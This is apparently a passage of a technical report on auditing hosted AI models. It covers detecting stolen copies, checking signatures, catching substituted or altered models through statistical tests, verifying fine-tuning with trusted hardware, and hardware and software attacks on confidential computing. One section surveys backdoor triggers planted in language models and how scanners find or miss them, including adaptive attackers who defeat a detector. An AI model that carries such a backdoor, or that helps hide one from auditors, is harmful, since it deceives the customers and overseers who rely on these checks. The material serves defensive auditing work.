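If the customer planted nothing, it can try a membership test, which checks whether a model predicts certain records better than similar records that were not in its training data. The signal from one record is weak because some records are easy for any model to predict. The two groups of records also have to be alike. If the customer compares last year's contracts with this year's, the test may only show that the model is worse at predicting text about recent events.

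Pooling many records gives stronger evidence. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong et al., 2026) describes a method for image models in which the owner keeps a random part of its training data secret. The tester counts how many of these images the suspect model reconstructs unusually well, then compares the result with unrelated models. With 5,000 secret images and a 1% false-positive rate on each, about 50 would pass by chance. If the images were independent, 90 passes would give a p-value below one in a million, the level the method requires. But the tester needs the suspect model's weights, which a host is unlikely to hand over.

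A host could fairly easily hide its use of a customer's data. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) describes a trainer that uses only part of the data, or trains one model on it and then distils that model into another. Existing methods that look for individual records failed against these tactics, so the paper proposes comparing overall patterns of meaning and vocabulary instead. For example, words typical of a set of medical conversations, such as "consult" and "symptoms", persisted after distillation. Such patterns could reveal that a host had hidden its use of a customer's data, but training on another clinic's conversations might leave similar ones.

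The customer can use the two groups of secret prompts described earlier to test whether the host trained on the outputs of the customer's model. It sends one group to its own hosted model in normal conversations, so that the answers enter the host's logs, and never sends the other. If the host's general model later reproduces only the first group's answers, the host probably trained on the logs. If it reproduces both groups' answers, the customer should suspect that the host used the adapter itself or the data behind it.

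### Copies that nobody can test

All these tests need the suspect's weights, its answers or its text. A government that runs a stolen model on its own machines, or a company that uses one only to write internal software, doesn't have to provide any of these. The original owner may not even know there is a model to test. If some of the model's text later appears in public, the owner would have to recognise it and collect enough for a text-only test.

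Finding no copy among public models is weak evidence that no theft occurred. If one stolen model in ten becomes publicly accessible and the tests catch 90% of those, the search detects only 9% of stolen models.

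## Checking whether a model has been altered or replaced

A saboteur may want to change how a model behaves without stealing it, and a host can save money by running a cheaper model than the one its customer paid for. Tests for stolen copies wouldn't reveal either problem. An auditor has to examine the model's stored files, the service's answers, and the records of how the host trained and ran the model.

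### Hashes and signatures

If a customer computed a hash of its model before uploading it, an auditor can compare that hash with the hash of the host's file. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash under SHA-256, a common hash function. Confirming that the customer's hash is genuine is harder, because someone who can replace a model may also be able to replace a hash stored beside it.

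A digital signature makes it possible to detect when an intruder has replaced both a model and its hash. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes another. Software uses the secret key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. The intruder can't produce a matching signature for the new hash without the secret key.

A model usually consists of several files. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the signing software lists the path and hash of every file in a manifest, then signs the manifest. This also protects files other than the weights, such as the one that defines how text is split into tokens. Changing that file can alter a model's answers even if the weights stay the same.

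The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs a project that signs models of any size or format in this way. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the project's software in April 2025. Signers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online identity. In the commands shown in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking a model states whose signature they expect. An auditor should confirm that a host's loading system also checks for the expected signer, because a system that accepts any valid signature would accept an intruder's.

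NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has also adopted the scheme. That October, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still classed the software as "alpha", an early stage of development.

Converting a model changes its hash. If the host has converted the model, the auditor can repeat the conversion from the signed original with the same software and settings. If the conversion produces identical output each time, the auditor's hash should match the host's.

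Even with a signature, a matching hash doesn't rule out tampering before the file was signed or after the host loaded it. After loading the correct weights, for instance, the host could apply an extra adapter. In a 2026 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif notes that no production system signs each answer to link it to a particular version of a model. Without such a link, a customer has to judge the running model by its answers.

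### Comparing a service's answers with a trusted copy's

Customers often reach a model through resellers, and *KBF* (2026) points out that the price gap between the best and cheapest models gives resellers a reason to secretly substitute a cheaper one. Most services choose words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. To detect a swap, a customer has to collect many answers from both the service and a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

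Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind, called a two-sample test. Its statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, which depends on a rule for measuring how similar two answers are. For text, such a rule is called a string kernel. The one that worked best simply counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. For answers to the same prompt, the statistic is

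*D* = (average similarity within the service's answers) + (average similarity within the trusted answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups).

For example, two 50-token answers from the service might match at 14 positions on average, two trusted answers at 12, and one answer of each kind at 11. *D* is then 14 + 12 − 22 = 4. If both groups came from the same model, *D* would be close to zero. To find out whether 4 is unusually large, the tester shuffles the answers between the groups and recalculates *D*, perhaps 1,000 times. If only eight shuffles give 4 or more, the p-value is about 0.8%.

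With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models, at a false-positive rate of 5%. It detected every swap between different models, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to an AI agent's choice of tools.

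Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services running four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. To avoid flagging services just for using 16-bit weights, they flagged a service only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions. They couldn't tell from a flag whether the provider had compressed the model, added a watermark or set it up incorrectly. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, and all of Together AI's services passed. The researchers disclose his connection to the company and say they didn't share the results with any provider before publication.

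A dishonest host might recognise a test that repeats the same prompts and send those prompts to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore designed a test that needs only one answer to each of 100 ordinary prompts:

1. Send each prompt to the service once, and generate 100 answers to it with a trusted copy of the model.
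2. Score every answer by how far down the trusted model's ranking its tokens come, using the average logarithm of their ranks.
3. Record where the service's answer falls among the 100 trusted ones. If it scores higher than 73 of them, its position is 0.73.
4. Check whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the models are the same.

The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

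*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²,

where *n* is the number of prompts and *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*th smallest position. With four prompts, positions of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are perfectly even and give 0.02. Positions of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.30, which looks suspicious but is still below the threshold of about 0.46 for a 5% false-positive rate. A test with only four prompts can rarely reach a firm conclusion.

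Zhu, Ye and colleagues measured the power of both tests while raising the share of answers from a substitute model from zero to 100%, then averaged the results. Against versions compressed to 4-bit weights, the rank test averaged 39% to 64% and the string test 21% to 63%. Against 8-bit versions, the rank test averaged only 5% to 13%, barely better than chance, since it raises false alarms 5% of the time. It averaged 86% to 90% against hidden instructions telling a model to ignore its safety training.

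Trivial differences can also cause a test to flag a service. The string test flagged one service offering Mistral 7B in every trial because it left out the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the string test flagged the service in only 21% of trials. The rank test had flagged it in 19% of trials even without the space.

Karvonen and colleagues note that both tests compare overall patterns of answers, whereas fixed-seed replay can check individual tokens. Replay requires the host to share its seeds, so a customer whose host won't share them has to rely on the weaker evidence from the two tests.

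### Allowing for honest differences between services

Honest hosts run the same model with different temperature settings and repetition penalties, and they may add their own system prompts. If auditors compare every service with one standard setup, they could wrongly accuse some of these hosts of altering or replacing the model.

In *API-TAIL* (2026), Mei, Tian and colleagues at the company TokenRhythm Technologies recalibrated both older tests to tolerate these differences. With 200 requests, both tests then had zero power to detect a host that used a cheaper model for 10% of its answers. The researchers developed an alternative based on the idea that an honest host's settings affect all its answers, while a model substituted only some of the time produces a few that stand out.

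Their test uses a trusted copy of the model to measure how surprising each answer is, compared with what the model would be expected to write:

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.

The test first finds the temperature at which the *z* scores add up to roughly zero, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings. It then counts the answers that still have a *z* above 3. To set the limit for this count, the researchers ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible setups and chose a number that none of them would exceed more than 5% of the time. In one version of the test, they flagged a host if more than seven of its 200 answers had a *z* above 3.

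| Claimed model | Model used for 10% of answers | Detected, short answers | Detected, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from a third-party host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

The false-positive rate was at most 6.9% for each of the 26 services that the researchers had classed as honest. But when they calibrated the test without settings that discourage repetition, it flagged the service run by Qwen's own developer in 27% of audits with short answers.

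The choice of acceptable setups also determines what the test can detect. The calibration included 4-bit weights, and with short answers the test hardly ever flagged hosts that used them. A customer who has paid for the uncompressed model would need to exclude compressed versions from the calibration. The contract should specify which versions and settings the host may use, so the auditor doesn't have to guess.

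All three tests need a trusted copy of the model, which a customer usually doesn't have if its host fine-tuned a secret one.

### Detecting changes without a trusted copy

A customer without the original model can still check whether a service has changed since an earlier date. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with few tokens, using prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the reply. Even at the lowest temperature, the service sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the service always gives the same word.

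The tester sends very short prompts three times each and keeps those that receive more than one answer. For five of these prompts, the tester records 50 answers each, and later collects three new answers to each for comparison. If an unchanged model gives two words equally often in response to a prompt, three answers will all be the same a quarter of the time, so one such result is weak evidence of a change. If the prompts are independent, the chance of this happening for all five is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

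In tests on nine models with up to 9 billion weights, this method scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The string test scored 0.61 at the same cost. The new method scored 0.87 at detecting a single step of fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion weights. The other changes could have come from updates, new hardware or tampering, which the test can't distinguish. It also can't show whether a service was running the right model when monitoring began.

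An unannounced change can be an honest mistake. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. When a test flags a change, the auditor should ask the host for its update records for that date and repeat the test. If the change persists and the host can't explain it, the auditor should treat it as a possible compromise.

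### Recording fine-tuning so that a client can check it later

A customer can learn little from a model's answers about how the host trained it. If the customer paid for three passes through its data, the host might run only one, and the result could still seem acceptable. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that keeps enough evidence for the customer to check parts of the host's work afterwards.

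Fine-tuning consists of many steps. At each step, the host passes a batch of examples through the model's layers, measures the error, works back through the layers to find out how each weight contributed, and adjusts the weights. AFTUNE divides this work into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. One configuration uses blocks of four layers and eight steps. The process works as follows:

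1. The host publishes a hash of the base model before any contract exists. The client hashes its own training data, and the two agree on the training settings.
2. During training, the host saves the values that pass forwards and backwards between blocks. It also saves the weights, along with the running totals that the training method uses to adjust them, at intervals.
3. The host sends the client hashes of all this material, which commits it to one version of events.
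4. When training has finished, the client chooses which blocks to check.
5. A trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner, loads the saved material for a chosen block and compares it with the hashes. It then repeats the calculation and checks that the results agree, apart from small rounding differences. The client learns only whether the block passed, so the host's weights stay secret.

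The host computes most of the hashes itself, so it could send hashes of false values. But the output of one block is the input of the next, so a false value has to be consistent with both blocks. This chain leads back to the base model and the client's data, whose hashes the host can't change. A false value can go undetected only if the client doesn't check the block where it first appears.

For each request to the finished model, the host records the values passing between groups of layers. The client can later pick a request and have the protected processor repeat part of the calculation. This would expose a host that had fine-tuned the right model and then served a cheaper one.

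Jin and colleagues measured the overhead on two open language models. The fine-tuning figures are for 2,048 examples, and the ranges come from varying the block size or recording interval.

| Task | Extra time | Data saved | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all of Llama-3.1-8B | 18–36% | 131–201 GB | 21–76 seconds |
| Fine-tuning all of Qwen3-14B | 11–28% | 179–304 GB | 30–122 seconds |
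| Training an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B | 16–17% | 115–118 GB | 34 seconds |
| Training an adapter for Qwen3-14B | 13–14% | 151–152 GB | 41 seconds |
| Answering one request with Llama-3.1-8B | 4–14% | 0.8–3.8 MB | 6–13 seconds |
| Answering one request with Qwen3-14B | 7–15% | 0.9–3.2 MB | 18–27 seconds |

The extra time seems acceptable, but storage could be a problem. If it grows in proportion to the number of examples, training a Llama adapter on 100,000 examples would produce about 5.6 TB of records for an adapter that might be only 100 MB. The fine-tuning figures are also for a simple training method. With AdamW, which is more common, the extra time for Llama rose from 21% to 33% in a comparable test.

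AFTUNE assumes that the protected processor is secure, which the next section examines. It also assumes that the base model was sound when the host published its hash, because an already corrupted base model would pass every check. Finally, the host must not be able to predict which blocks the client will choose. Jin and colleagues recommend that the client wait until training is over to run its checks, since a host that sees early checks might learn the client's habits.

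Low numerical precision also limits these checks. When the researchers used a common 16-bit number format to answer requests, rounding errors were sometimes as large as the changes a dishonest host would need to make to alter an answer. They recommend using at least 32-bit numbers for checking answers. 32-bit numbers take twice as much memory, so a host may be reluctant to use them for a whole service.

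### How many steps to check

If a host altered a fraction *a* of the training steps and the client checks *n* steps at random, the probability of catching at least one altered step is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

If the host altered 5% of the steps, 60 checks will catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the run as long as the run is much longer than the sample, so 60 checks work about equally well for 10,000 steps or a million.

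The formula gives a much lower chance of detection when the altered share is small. If the host altered 1% of the steps, 60 checks would detect the tampering only 45% of the time.

Sampling is very unlikely to catch a single altered step. If one of 10,000 steps is false, 60 checks have a 0.6% chance of including it, and the client would have to check 9,500 steps to have a 95% chance. Checking the other steps doesn't reveal the change, because the earlier ones are correct and the later ones are correct calculations that start from the wrong weights. Sampling therefore works well against a host that skips work to save money, since it has to skip a lot to save much, but poorly against a saboteur who needs only one change.

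Jin and colleagues calculated that if a host training Llama-3.1-8B skipped half the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks would catch it 99.3% of the time. But if tampering with the weights affected only one block, the client would have to check half of all the blocks to have a 50% chance of finding it.

A client can catch a particular kind of tampering more often by checking the places where it would have to appear. In one example, a host replaces 10% of the training examples, and a random check of 20% of the blocks catches this 36% of the time. Checking only the blocks where data enters the model raises the rate to 97.8% with half as many checks. These checks appear to cover most of the 16 such blocks in a short run, so covering the same share of a longer run would take many more.

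The only way to be sure of finding a single false block is to check every block. The Llama run with blocks of four layers and eight steps has about 128 blocks and took 76 seconds to train. Checking them one after another, at 48 seconds each, would take about an hour and three-quarters. Several protected processors could share the work, and the client might reserve full checks for models whose failure would be especially dangerous.

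### Searching for hidden behaviour

A saboteur may have altered a model so that it behaves normally until its input contains a particular word or phrase. This alteration is called a backdoor, and the word or phrase is its trigger. Comparing answers to ordinary prompts is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the prompts won't contain the trigger. An auditor who also lacks reliable training records can only search the model itself.

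*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models and selects the token that stands out most as the candidate. In one case, it selected "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens, and the full trigger was "Quartz ledger:".

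The method's top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Khilar ran the method without specifying the trigger, its length or whether a backdoor existed. But the auditor needs the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, which a customer does not have if the host keeps its base model secret. In a separate test, the method flagged none of six clean models. Six is too few to establish a low false-positive rate, since a method that wrongly flagged 39% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

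The two models had only about 360 million weights each and had learned an artificial task. Khilar also tested the method against attackers who knew how it worked, and two of them defeated it completely. Finding the trace isn't enough to remove the backdoor, which still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values.

Khilar's review of earlier work shows that results depend heavily on model size and prior knowledge. Some detectors of corrupted adapters were almost perfect, but one had to be trained on 400 clean and 100 corrupted adapters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, this type of detector scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion. In a public competition to recover triggers, one common approach found about 16% of them, no better than a simple method based on random sentences.

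Searches that run the suspect model have had some success. The best result Khilar cites, apparently from Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, is 36 of 41 backdoored models detected with no false positives. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the scanner tries to make a model repeat memorised training examples, then looks for phrases that could be triggers. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour it causes. The scanner works mainly on fixed phrases and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

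*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of the 512 passages that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This is consistent with the 36 out of 41 result, because a broad theme has no single phrase for the model to repeat. But an auditor doesn't know in advance which kind of trigger to look for.

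Auditing is harder when the auditor can only send the model questions. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a search for backdoor triggers on six models, using each answer as the next question. The search found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds and raised a false alarm in two of 1,185 rounds on clean models. If the rounds were independent, 100 of them would find a trigger about 89% of the time but raise a false alarm on a clean model about 16% of the time. However, the 2.16% is an average, and the rate for the easiest model, Qwen-3, was 7%, so 100 rounds would be much less effective on some of the others.

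A backdoor is easier to detect as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal values, which scored above 0.99 at detecting when test models were about to misbehave. Some were built without knowledge of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated prompts that contained triggers from other prompts almost perfectly, but its researchers already knew the triggers. A host could run a probe continuously and raise an alarm when someone used a trigger. During an audit, however, a probe would detect the backdoor only if one of the auditor's prompts contained the trigger.

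Khilar cites proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some kinds of neural network can contain a backdoor that no practical examination of the weights would detect. The proofs cover simpler networks than current language models, and attackers who choose the weights directly instead of fine-tuning on corrupted data. They rule out a general search that is guaranteed to find every backdoor, but they don't show that every backdoor is undetectable.

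A saboteur could also give a model a hidden objective that needs no trigger, such as favouring one company's products whenever it gives advice. A search for trigger phrases would find nothing, so the detection rates above don't apply. An auditor with the original model could ask both versions many questions on subjects where someone would profit from a biased answer, and look for a consistent difference. Without the original, the auditor would have to judge bias from one model's answers alone, and would probably miss a slight preference on a subject nobody thought to test.

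## Proof from secure hardware and cryptography

A host normally has to decrypt a customer's model to run it, and the host's administrators may then be able to read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model inside a trusted execution environment, a shielded part of the processor. The hardware gives the customer signed evidence of which software is running there. The customer still has to trust the chip maker, but in principle doesn't have to trust the host.

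### Releasing the key only to approved software

Cloud companies divide each physical machine into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The program that manages them, the hypervisor, can ordinarily read all their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory and keeps the hypervisor out. A customer can use one to run a model as follows:

1. The customer encrypts the weights, sends them to the host and keeps the key. It also approves a particular set of software for running the model and records its hash.
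2. The host starts a confidential virtual machine with that software. The processor computes a hash of the software as it loads, called a measurement.
3. The virtual machine generates a public key and a matching secret key, which stays in protected memory.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the public key, the version of its own internal software (firmware), and a random number that the customer has just sent. This signed report is an attestation.
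5. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and the measurement against the approved hash. It also checks the firmware version and the random number, which shows that nobody is reusing an old report.
6. If everything is correct, the customer encrypts the model's key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only that virtual machine can recover the key and decrypt the weights.

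Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own attestation and an encrypted connection to the virtual machine.

A customer would usually have an automated key-release service do the last two steps, because machines restart often. Whoever controls that service can approve their own software, so the customer shouldn't let the host run it. An auditor can test the service with a decoy model by changing one byte of the approved software, using outdated firmware, or sending the previous day's report. The service should refuse to release the key in all three cases.

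A correct measurement shows that the approved software is running, but not that the software is safe. The customer also needs someone to read the source code, build the software from it, and confirm that the hash of the result matches the measurement.

### What NVIDIA's threat model leaves open

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes what the company's version of this arrangement is meant to protect. It distinguishes between the company that owns the model, the business that supplies data, and the operator of the machines. A customer that uploads its own model and sends it questions is both the model owner and the data supplier, and the host is the operator.

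| Protected against | Left open |
|---|---|
| Host administrators reading the virtual machine's memory | Malicious software in the set that the model's owner approved |
| Attackers copying unencrypted weights from a disk | Flaws in the code that runs the model |
| Attackers extracting keys from the virtual machine's ordinary secret storage | An application that logs users' data |
| Standard debugging and administrative tools | A compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service |
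| | Side channels and physical attacks |

Attestation can't reveal flaws in the code that runs the model. If a bug lets an ordinary user read the weights through the chat service, the processor will still correctly report that the approved software is running. An auditor therefore has to test that software as thoroughly as any other program exposed to the internet.

A side channel is an indirect clue to secret data, such as how long a calculation takes or which parts of memory it uses. Encryption doesn't hide these clues. Confidential computing also doesn't guarantee that a service will be available, so the host can still turn the machine off or refuse to start it.

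NVIDIA's confidential computing technology for GPUs is easy for customers to adopt, but its complexity and proprietary design make it hard for security researchers to understand how it works, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). An auditor who accepts a GPU's attestation is therefore relying heavily on NVIDIA's assurances.

### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

Memory encryption is supposed to ensure that someone who taps the connection between a processor and its memory sees only scrambled data. Four attacks published in 2025 and 2026 got around this encryption using an interposer, a small device placed on that connection.

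The Battering RAM and WireTap attacks, both from 2025, worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where researchers developed Battering RAM, says the attack device costs less than 50 euros. In October 2025 the WireTap researchers extended their work to DDR5, the type in current servers, with an attack called TEE.fail. They extracted attestation signing keys from fully updated Intel machines. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail also defeats attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends on a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor.

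These DDR5 attacks only monitored the connection. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that interferes with it, using a device built from $159 of parts. The device stops some new data from reaching memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. Intel's and AMD's designs check that memory is encrypted but not that it is up to date. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the companies left out this check so they could protect the large amounts of memory in cloud servers.

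On Intel's TDX, a technology for confidential virtual machines, the researchers read another virtual machine's private memory and then restored its original state, leaving no sign of tampering. They also made a virtual machine they controlled produce a valid attestation for software it wasn't running. TDX's optional, stronger memory protection didn't prevent this forgery.

A forged attestation could expose a model's weights directly. It would carry a valid signature and the approved measurement, so the customer's key-release service would send the key to the attacker's virtual machine. An attacker needs only one such machine to decrypt a complete copy of the weights.

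In its announcement about *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated its position that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its protections, and AMD took the same position. In response to Battering RAM, Intel also pointed to an extra encryption feature on some of its processors and urged customers to protect their machines physically, according to SecurityWeek. The researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the Battering RAM flaw. De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing it.

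The companies' position is reasonable for a customer that trusts the host's buildings and worries mainly about remote intruders, but it is much less helpful to one that wants protection from the host, which controls the buildings. De Meulemeester and colleagues say an attacker could get the brief access that DDRop needs through data-centre staff, tampering during delivery or legal compulsion.

Intel notes that owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. A customer could use these certificates to release keys only to a list of machines in a known building, and an auditor could visit and inspect some of them. The list would stop someone from using a forged attestation on a machine elsewhere, but not from tampering with a listed machine between inspections.

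### Attacks that need only software

Confidential computing is meant to protect against a dishonest administrator who controls the hypervisor. *Mior* (September 2026) describes how such an administrator could defeat AMD's SEV-SNP, the counterpart to Intel's TDX, without touching the hardware. A malicious hypervisor could read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestations. *SKYFALL* describes a side channel that leaks data from AMD's confidential virtual machines to privileged software. AMD assigned the side channel an entry in the public register of security flaws.

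Another attack lets a host fake the firmware version in an attestation. AMD's processors sign attestations with a key that depends on the firmware version, so that a host can't run old, vulnerable firmware while claiming to have updated it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software alone can extract the secret behind these keys from first-generation SEV-SNP processors. A customer may therefore want to refuse that generation, whatever firmware version its attestations show.

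These discoveries also affect how far an auditor should trust old attestations. A customer that released a key to an AMD machine in June 2026 may have followed the best advice of the time, but the machine could already have had the weakness behind *Mior*. The auditor should keep a record of each machine's processor and firmware, and recheck that record whenever researchers publish a new attack.

### Independent audits of confidential AI services

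Meta, Google and Apple use confidential computing to run AI on data from people's phones without letting their own staff read it. These services are designed to protect users' messages rather than customers' weights, but they depend on the same attestations. Outside reviewers have published audits of Meta's and Google's services.

| Service | Reviewer | Effort | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Private Processing, for WhatsApp | Trail of Bits | 12 weeks | 28, including 8 of high severity |
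| Meta's message summaries, which use Private Processing | NCC Group | 115 person-days | 21 |
| Google's Private AI Compute | NCC Group | 100 person-days | Several, with low ratings for the most notable |

Trail of Bits, a security company, reviewed Meta's service before its launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four serious problems with its attestations:

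- The system loaded some configuration settings after the processor had computed the measurement. A malicious insider could have used these settings to run their own code without changing the attestation.
- The measurement also left out tables that describe the machine's hardware. A malicious hypervisor could have used false tables to gain access to protected memory.
- The system trusted the firmware's own account of its version instead of checking AMD's signed certificate.
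- Attestations contained no random number from the user's device. An attacker who broke into the protected system once could have reused its attestation indefinitely, on a fake server anywhere in the world.

These issues all came from the way Meta had used the processor, not from flaws in the processor itself, and Trail of Bits expects other companies to make similar mistakes. Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partially before launch. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were of low severity or informational. Trail of Bits recommends more negative testing, which means giving a system bad inputs to see whether it fails safely. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists all 28 issues.

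NCC Group (2025), another security company, reviewed the design and source code of the message-summary service, including its attestations and GPU settings, and retested Meta's fixes. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports how much effort the review took, and heise online's *Writing Help* reports how many findings it produced.

Researchers later found another weakness in the kind of connection that Meta's service uses. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert a connection so that a user's device checks a genuine server's attestation but then encrypts data for a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's service was among those affected, even though two companies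 had already audited it.

In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the overall design and selected components of Google's service for NCC Group. They reported that the timing of requests might let an attacker identify a user under certain conditions, and that an attacker could overload parts of the system. They did not review the phone apps or the AMD-based platform that provides much of the hardware protection. They weren't permitted to test for themselves whether crashes saved users' data, so they watched a Google employee run the test over a shared screen.

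In Google's design, the user's phone trusts a key held by Google instead of checking the servers' attestations itself. Another Google system checks the attestations before allowing anyone to use that key. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design gives strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could still extract users' data if it decided to. They consider this unavoidable because Google also designs the AI chips. Google said it would let outside experts inspect the attestations in future releases.

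NCC Group's *Public Report* is more relevant to companies that upload models. It assesses Google's Confidential Space, which isolates customers' sensitive programs and data in the cloud. The reviewers mainly tested the running system in a production environment, which can reveal faults that reading source code would miss.

Apple does not appear to have published a comparable independent audit of its Private Cloud Compute service. In June, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) announced in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the service would also run on Google's machines, using Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's GPUs. Apple and Google developed open-source software for these machines so that outsiders could inspect it, but this doesn't show that anyone has inspected it thoroughly. Three months later, researchers described the DDRop attack on TDX, but they didn't report testing it on Apple's service.

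### Attestable Audits

Auditors can also use confidential computing to test a secret model with secret questions. A developer may not want to give an auditor its weights, and the auditor may not want to give the developer questions that it could train the model to answer. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed that both sides send encrypted files to a trusted execution environment, which runs the test and publishes only the result. Their design has six security goals:

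- **Model verifiability:** the attestation identifies the exact weights and code.
- **Audit verifiability:** the result comes from an approved version of the test.
- **Confidentiality:** the weights and the test questions stay secret.
- **Transparency:** anyone can see the hashes of the model, the test and the software that ran them, and can check how that software was built.
- **Statelessness:** nothing from one user's session remains for the next.
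- **Output verifiability:** users can confirm that a later answer came from the audited model.

The protected environment computes hashes of the model, the test program and the test questions. It runs the test and puts the hashes and the score in one attestation, which goes into a public log. The developer can't later attach the score to a different model, because the hashes wouldn't match.

When the developer offers the model to the public, another protected environment computes the hash of the weights and runs them only if it matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with an attestation linking the model, the user's question, the answer and the audit score. A user who received a harmful answer could show it and its attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

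The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a trusted execution environment. These enclaves had no GPU and limited memory, so the researchers compressed the model to 4-bit weights. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests covering general knowledge, summarising text and toxic conversations. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on an ordinary processor and the 16-bit version on a GPU.

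| | Protected environment | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure matches the ordinary processor. By the prices in the table, the protected environment cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The expense is still small for a model of this size, at about $58 for a test that uses a million tokens, but the test would take more than six days, compared with about 83 minutes on the GPU. The researchers expect that a version with confidential GPUs could cost as little as five times as much as ordinary GPU use.

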